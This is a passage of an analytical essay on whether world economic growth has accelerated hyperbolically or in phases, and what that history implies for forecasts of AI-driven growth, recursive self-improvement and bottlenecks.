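Because the data don't settle the question, Garfinkel looks to other evidence. In a follow-up comment, he gives five reasons to favour a phase transition, but notes that he is presenting only one side.

The first argument for a separate step is that most economic historians believe there was one. Mokyr explicitly describes such a change, and Allen's feedback loop between wages and machines is another version of the idea. Garfinkel knew of no prominent economic historian who thought growth followed the same rules throughout. Their view carries some weight because they use far more evidence than estimates of world output. But as Garfinkel acknowledges, they disagree about what the decisive change was, and much of their work explains why Britain industrialised first, a question on which the population theory makes no prediction.

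He also points out how local the Industrial Revolution was. China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly thirty times as many people, yet historians think its technology hardly improved in the same period. Kremer's theory, which treats the connected world as a whole, can't explain that.

Garfinkel's third reason is that growth rates differ enormously among modern countries for reasons unrelated to size. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1760, and removing them would have made growth rise suddenly. This makes a phase transition more plausible, but it doesn't show that the same barriers existed everywhere or that they fell at the same time.

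Fourth, economists have built models in which growth changes phase, including two-sector models like Hansen and Prescott's. Garfinkel doesn't necessarily believe any of them. They show that a phase transition is possible, but few people would deny that.

His last reason, that growth had different sources before and after industrialisation, seems the strongest. China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops (first a fast-ripening rice, later plants from the Americas), newly drained or terraced land, and wider markets. Better machines contributed little, and production was held back by the energy limits of what Wrigley called an organic economy. A single equation with fixed constants would have to describe the economy equally well before and after industrialisation.

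Garfinkel considers a phase transition at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola, but not necessarily much more so. If growth before the Industrial Revolution did not follow a hyperbola, he thinks it was most likely irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate, rather than neatly exponential.

### A transition that took centuries

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use, but thinks that dropping them makes little difference. He says they contained some of the best evidence for continuous acceleration, but also some of the best evidence against it, because growth in those centuries was slower than hyperbolic growth would imply.

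The record since 1500 is better than the earlier one, and Christiano thinks it fits a switch between constant rates very badly. World growth had already risen a good deal before 1760. He agrees that hunting and farming could have been distinct phases, because food people grow can increase at a different rate from food they find, but he sees no comparable reason for a sharp break at the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel himself says coal, an obvious candidate, mattered little for growth until the nineteenth century.

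Britain's transition was also slow, with growth of total output rising in stages between 1700 and 1850. That does not look like a single, quick switch between growth rates. Hanson ran into the same problem when fitting his model, because he needed either an unexplained fourth growth mode or a transition lasting centuries.

A phase transition can be slow, however. Garfinkel sees no reason why the path between two phases should look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, where new methods spread unevenly. He also attributes part of the rise before 1800 to a one-time event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. The figures for those centuries are also still partly guesses. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. These points are fair, but if the transition can take three hundred years and follow almost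 any path, hardly any record of those years could be evidence against the phase transition account.

Christiano makes a similar objection to Garfinkel's explanation of the change. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including their energy supply, education, financial and legal institutions, and attitudes to commerce. If growth depends on all of these and they change at different times, it should rise gradually, so the list supports a sharp break only if something made them all change together. Garfinkel answers that one change may have set off others, as in Allen's account, where trade raised wages, and high wages made coal-burning machines worth developing. He admits that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

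They also disagree about how to count the evidence. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any century, thousands of years of slow growth are strong evidence against a steady tendency to accelerate. Christiano thinks the chance of a change depends on how much the economy grows. Output took thousands of years to double in early farming societies and takes about two decades now, so he counts a recent century as much as several ancient millennia. Counting in doublings makes the poor ancient data less important and the period since 1973 more important, because its two doublings without any acceleration are a large part of the record. Christiano grants that decades of slower growth should raise our estimate of the chance of stagnation.

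### Any exponent above zero

In the same discussion, Roodman says he mostly agrees with Christiano and adds two objections, one of them about the value of b. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth mainly as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, so that b is 1, and had found little support for that. But a curve has a singularity whenever b is above zero. By the formula given earlier, an economy growing by 3 percent a year is 33 years from the singularity if b is 1, 61 years if it is 0.55 and 167 years if it is 0.2. Garfinkel agreed that the important question is whether b is above zero. His confidence interval includes many values above zero, so his regression fails to reject exponential growth but gives little reason to believe in it.

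Roodman also objects that the rival accounts lack a testable model. A claim that population follows a certain curve plus an error can't be tested without further assumptions about the error. Any curve would pass, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error can absorb whatever the curve gets wrong. A proper test must specify how large the errors should be and check that they are independent of one another. Hanson did not do this, and neither did Garfinkel in most of his comparisons. Roodman did, and found that his own model is flawed.

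He adds that he has seen no simple theory in which growth comes in episodes, meaning equations that produce each jump from the state of the economy just before it. Hansen and Prescott's model does produce one such jump, from farms to factories, so the objection applies mainly to theories of a whole series of jumps. Even for a series, a simple equation may be missing because the history itself was not simple. Garfinkel would be surprised if one variable and a few fixed constants described ten thousand years of history.

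Roodman's reading of the evidence is closer to Garfinkel's than these objections suggest. He built his model partly to test whether the Industrial Revolution could be random noise around a steady acceleration. When he fitted it only to the years up to 1700, it gave world output about a 10 percent chance of reaching its actual 1820 level. That probability is too high to rule out noise, but together with the run of high observations up to 1913 and low ones after 1960, it persuaded him that the model leaves something out. He says that growth may be best described as episodic, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

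### What the data can decide

The growth rate of world output has certainly risen. World output was about $74 trillion in 2019. If it had always grown by 3 percent a year, it would have been less than one dollar 1,100 years earlier. The hyperbola that fits output before 1960 fairly clearly does not fit the years since.

Deciding whether growth before 1500 accelerated gently or not at all depends on population figures that could easily be wrong by half. More elaborate statistics can't make up for errors that large, but reliable population estimates for a few large regions over several thousand years might. Christiano thinks the long population series for China is the only existing one that could be informative by itself, but he and Garfinkel interpret it differently.

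A phase transition doesn't imply that growth has settled for good, though it is sometimes taken to. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that if industry was a new growth mode, a faster one might follow. Hanson's paper was an attempt to predict when. Roodman observes that a long enough series of such modes also ends in a singularity. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the last. Ten doublings at 15 years each take 150 years, the next ten take a year and a half, and the ten after that take less than six days. Infinitely many modes would fit into about 152 years. Hanson says it is unclear how many faster modes could follow the next one, but he thinks it very likely that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

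Slowdowns have also ended before. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a summary of Roodman's work published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that earlier slowdowns gave way to bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. On Kremer's figures, world population was slightly smaller in 1400 than in 1200, and then grew faster than ever. But that stall came after plague and famine, while the present slowdown has come with rising incomes and falling birth rates. The earlier record doesn't show how a slowdown of this kind ends.

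Garfinkel suggests using the two past jumps in the growth rate as a crude guide. On that basis, he would put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent, but below what hyperbolic growth would imply. He gives no date. The first two jumps were several thousand years apart, so another could be millennia away. But by Hanson's count, world output doubled about eight times between them, and it has doubled more than eight times since industry began, so measured in doublings another jump is already due.

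## What the episode implies for growth driven by AI

Forecasters draw two different lessons from the Industrial Revolution. Some treat it as a rise from one steady growth rate to a higher one, and expect artificial intelligence to bring another such rise, perhaps to 4 or 5 percent a year. Others see it as the late part of a long acceleration that stopped only because richer parents began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. On that view, AI could restart the acceleration because extra output could go into building artificial researchers instead, and growth could reach 30 percent a year or more.

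### Another step like the earlier ones

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, growth of world output per person in the model falls to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at about 2.1 percent. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. Ye, Tol and Wang treat the two AI cases as lower and upper bounds.

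At 2 percent a year, output per person grows 2.7-fold in 50 years. At 2.3 times that rate, or 4.6 percent, it grows 9.5-fold and doubles every 15 years instead of every 35. If growth climbs evenly from 2 to 4.6 percent over the 50 years, output per person grows about fivefold. These gains are large, but the growth rate does not rise without limit.

Ye and colleagues base the factor of 2.3 on three past increases. The table compares those increases with the assumed effect of AI, in percent a year.

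| Episode | Quantity | Before | After | Ratio | Rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | English productivity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Second, from about 1870 | World output per person | 0.54 | 1.20 | 2.24 | 0.7 |
| Third, after 1970 | World output per person | 1.20 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.3 |
| AI, assumed for 2100 | World output per person | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

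The ratios are very similar, but they measure different things. The English figure is for productivity and comes from Bouscasse and colleagues, whose 2023 draft would have given a ratio of 2. British output per person grew almost 5 times as fast in the first half of the nineteenth century as in the first half of the eighteenth.

The third ratio is the weakest. It starts from the 1.20 percent where the second ends, so it seems to skip the decades between 1914 and 1970. On Maddison's figures, growth of world output per person roughly halved after 1973, as computers were spreading. World averages also include countries that were catching up with the richest ones. In countries at the technological frontier, growth stayed near 2 percent a year, so the ratio for the digital revolution is about one.

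It is also unclear why a new technology should multiply the growth rate rather than add to it. Adding the past increases of 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points to a growth rate of 1.8 percent gives 2.1 to 3.1 percent in 2100. The lower figure matches Ye and colleagues' cautious case.

The model can't settle this, because Ye and colleagues chose its parameters to produce a rise of the size they had found in the past. In their equation, AI adds to TFP growth in proportion to

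(AI output above its baseline) / A^β

where A is TFP and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the cautious case they set β at 3.1, an estimate by Bloom and co-authors, but for the industrial-revolution case they simply assumed a value of 2. At 2, the extra AI output has to quadruple each time TFP doubles to keep adding the same amount to growth. At 3.1 it has to grow 8.6-fold.

A factor of 2.3 is therefore a reasonable scenario but a poor prediction. Hanson reads the same history as a series of growth modes and expects the next one to be more than a hundred times as fast as the industrial mode.

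### Researchers that output can buy

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether "explosive growth", which he defined as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, could occur before 2100. Growth of 30 percent is about ten times the present rate and would double output every 2.6 years. He argued that AI could restore the feedback loop between people and ideas that falling fertility had broken. More ideas would still raise output, but the extra output would now pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly compares gains in software efficiency to growth in the population of researchers, since they let the same computers do more research.

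Davidson also pointed out that many ordinary growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers completely. In the factory of Hansen and Prescott's model, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32 percent. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles output. Let M be the stock of machines, A the output of each machine, and s the share of output that goes into building more. Ignoring wear and tear,

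growth rate of M = sA

If A improves at a constant percentage rate, this growth rate rises without limit, although M stays finite on every date. Now suppose machines also do the research. Putting M in place of researchers in the equation for ideas gives

dA/dt = δM^k A^p

Together, the two equations imply that A eventually rises in proportion to M^(k/(2−p)), so the growth rate of M does too. This is hyperbolic growth, with b equal to k/(2−p). If k is 1 and p is −2, as Bloom's case studies suggest, b is one-quarter. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. With b at one-quarter, the singularity is 133 years away when the stock of machines is growing by 3 percent a year, and 13 years away at 30 percent.

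Davidson was cautious about the result, which depends on machines doing all the work. According to Open Philanthropy, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI drives explosive growth this century, and at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 world output is doubling only every 50 years or so. The first figure combines a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that explosive growth then follows. He made these estimates before today's AI systems existed. The experts in a survey he cited were far more conservative. On average they forecast that output per person would grow 2.1 percent a year to 2100, but the survey had not prompted them to think about AI.

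Trammell and Korinek place Davidson's argument within a family of models in which AI replaces labour in production, in research or in both. Korinek and Davidson later worked together on a more general model, presented in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It divides research into sectors, such as software and hardware. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

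The condition for accelerating growth uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. Suppose 1 percent more technology in either software or hardware raises the flow of new ideas by 0.7 percent in that sector and by 0.4 percent in the other. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both technologies rise by 1 percent, both flows rise by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. The figure of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, and growth accelerates when this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

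In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years, not counting the time needed to automate software research. But if each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time, Ord's argument about delays applies, and growth could settle at a higher rate, much as those who forecast another step up in the growth rate expect.

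### When an acceleration sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look more closely at the software part of the loop. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power ("compute") to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues show that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily bring an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would.

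More efficient algorithms affect further progress in two ways. Directly, they make the next improvement easier or harder to find, which is what the exponent p measures. They also produce more capable AI systems, which help with the research. The total elasticity of progress is

E = p + (effect of capabilities on progress × effect of efficiency on capabilities)

with both effects expressed as elasticities. If E is below 1, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, and the acceleration fizzles out. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If E is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If p is −0.5, for example, the route through capabilities has to contribute more than 1.5.

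An E that stayed at 1.1 for ever would meet Ord's blow-up condition, but Cunningham and colleagues think E is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one of them. If the compute costs of the steps add up, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When A₁ and A₂ are both 1, A is 0.5. Raising A₂ tenfold lifts A to 0.91, and raising it a hundredfold lifts A to 0.99. While A₁ stays at 1, no improvement in A₂ can take A beyond 1. Efficiency nearly doubles in a spurt, then stalls until someone improves the other step. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. One that already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

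*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. A period of self-amplification can end because the remaining problems are harder. But companies that learn from one another's improvements could form a self-amplifying group even if none could accelerate alone.

### The strength of the loop today

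Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

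They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence for any gain in engineers' productivity was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

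The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would imply only 4 percent per point. Both figures are averages over a period in which AI's contribution seems to have been rising, so the latest systems may add more per point than earlier ones.

The required 15 percent is just as uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. But effort may be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this as research effort would raise the threshold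 again.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether the threshold is near.

### If AI does all AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen once AI does all AI research and development. The paper, which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports Anthropic's own estimate that AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

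With full automation, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the quality of the software. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the return to research effort. In the notation used earlier,

r = k/(1−p)

In semi-endogenous theory, the ratio r converts growth in the number of researchers into growth of technology. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Bloom's results imply an r of about one-third for the American economy, so progress in research that followed the same pattern would keep slowing even after full automation. Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three areas of AI research, which gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9.

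Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The evidence for an r above 1 is weak. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which is a rough measure. Their data also come from years when compute grew very quickly, and some of the progress they attribute to software may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of computers. The estimates also leave out some progress, such as improvements that developers make after a model's initial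 training, so the true value could be higher. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits.

The 17-month estimate also leaves out delays. By the same formula, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, and the curve reaches infinity after roughly 19 months. Yet training a leading AI system can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same system without training a new one, but they don't know how much improvement this would allow.

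The estimates by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible, because one describes AI research after full automation and the other AI research now. Chan and colleagues accept that today's productivity gains are too small to trigger an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for one.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links will hold back AI-driven growth. A weak link is a task that other work depends on and that stays slow when everything around it speeds up. It limits the whole economy in the same way that the unimproved step limits a training run. The idea is closely related to Baumol's cost disease.

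Suppose AI makes some tasks free and instant while the amount of all other work stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value Harley and Crafts assumed for manufactures, food and services, output can rise only this far:

| Tasks AI takes over, as a share of costs | Maximum output, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
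| 99% | 100 |

If displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, the limits would be higher but still finite. Growth can continue only if AI keeps taking over more of those tasks. In this example, the remaining share must shrink by about 2 percent a year for growth of 2 percent a year, and by 23 percent a year for growth of 30 percent. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

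Jones and Tonetti estimate that AI and automation will raise output by around 4 percent by 2040, according to Ye and colleagues. Spread over 15 years, that adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, also think the usual picture of an intelligence explosion is too narrow. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview with them, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu compares it to "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities were changing too. The history of steam power supports him, since its use grew quickly in the early nineteenth century but added almost nothing to British growth before 1830.

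Erdil and Besiroglu still expect growth to rise well above its present rate. They think AI, together with many other changes, will transform the economy, and Patel summarises their view as an economy that eventually doubles every year. They disagree with believers in an intelligence explosion mainly about how and when this will happen. Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. They spoke before the advances of 2026, so their dates may be too late, but their argument about complementary changes doesn't depend on the dates.

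### From better AI to higher output

AI could improve very quickly without much effect on economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise output across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to accelerate. An AI system can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster, but progress in biology may require slow and expensive experiments. An acceleration could therefore transform mathematics and software while the rest of the economy changes gradually.

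Slower growth in the wider economy would in turn weaken the loop that Davidson described in 2021, because output has to pay for the computers. That loop already operates within AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But most of the money these companies spend comes from investors who expect much larger revenues in future. Local opposition can also limit data-centre construction, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

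Published estimates of how much AI will add to productivity differ widely. Among those Ye and colleagues collect, Daron Acemoglu expects TFP to be only 0.5 to 0.7 percent higher after a decade, while Martin Baily and co-authors expect annual growth to rise by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Only gains near the top of that range would come close to doubling growth at the frontier.

So far there is little sign of such a change. American productivity growth has recovered recently, but only to its pace of 1995–2005. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That would be much too little to double frontier growth,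 though slightly more than the 0.3 points by which English productivity growth rose during the Industrial Revolution.
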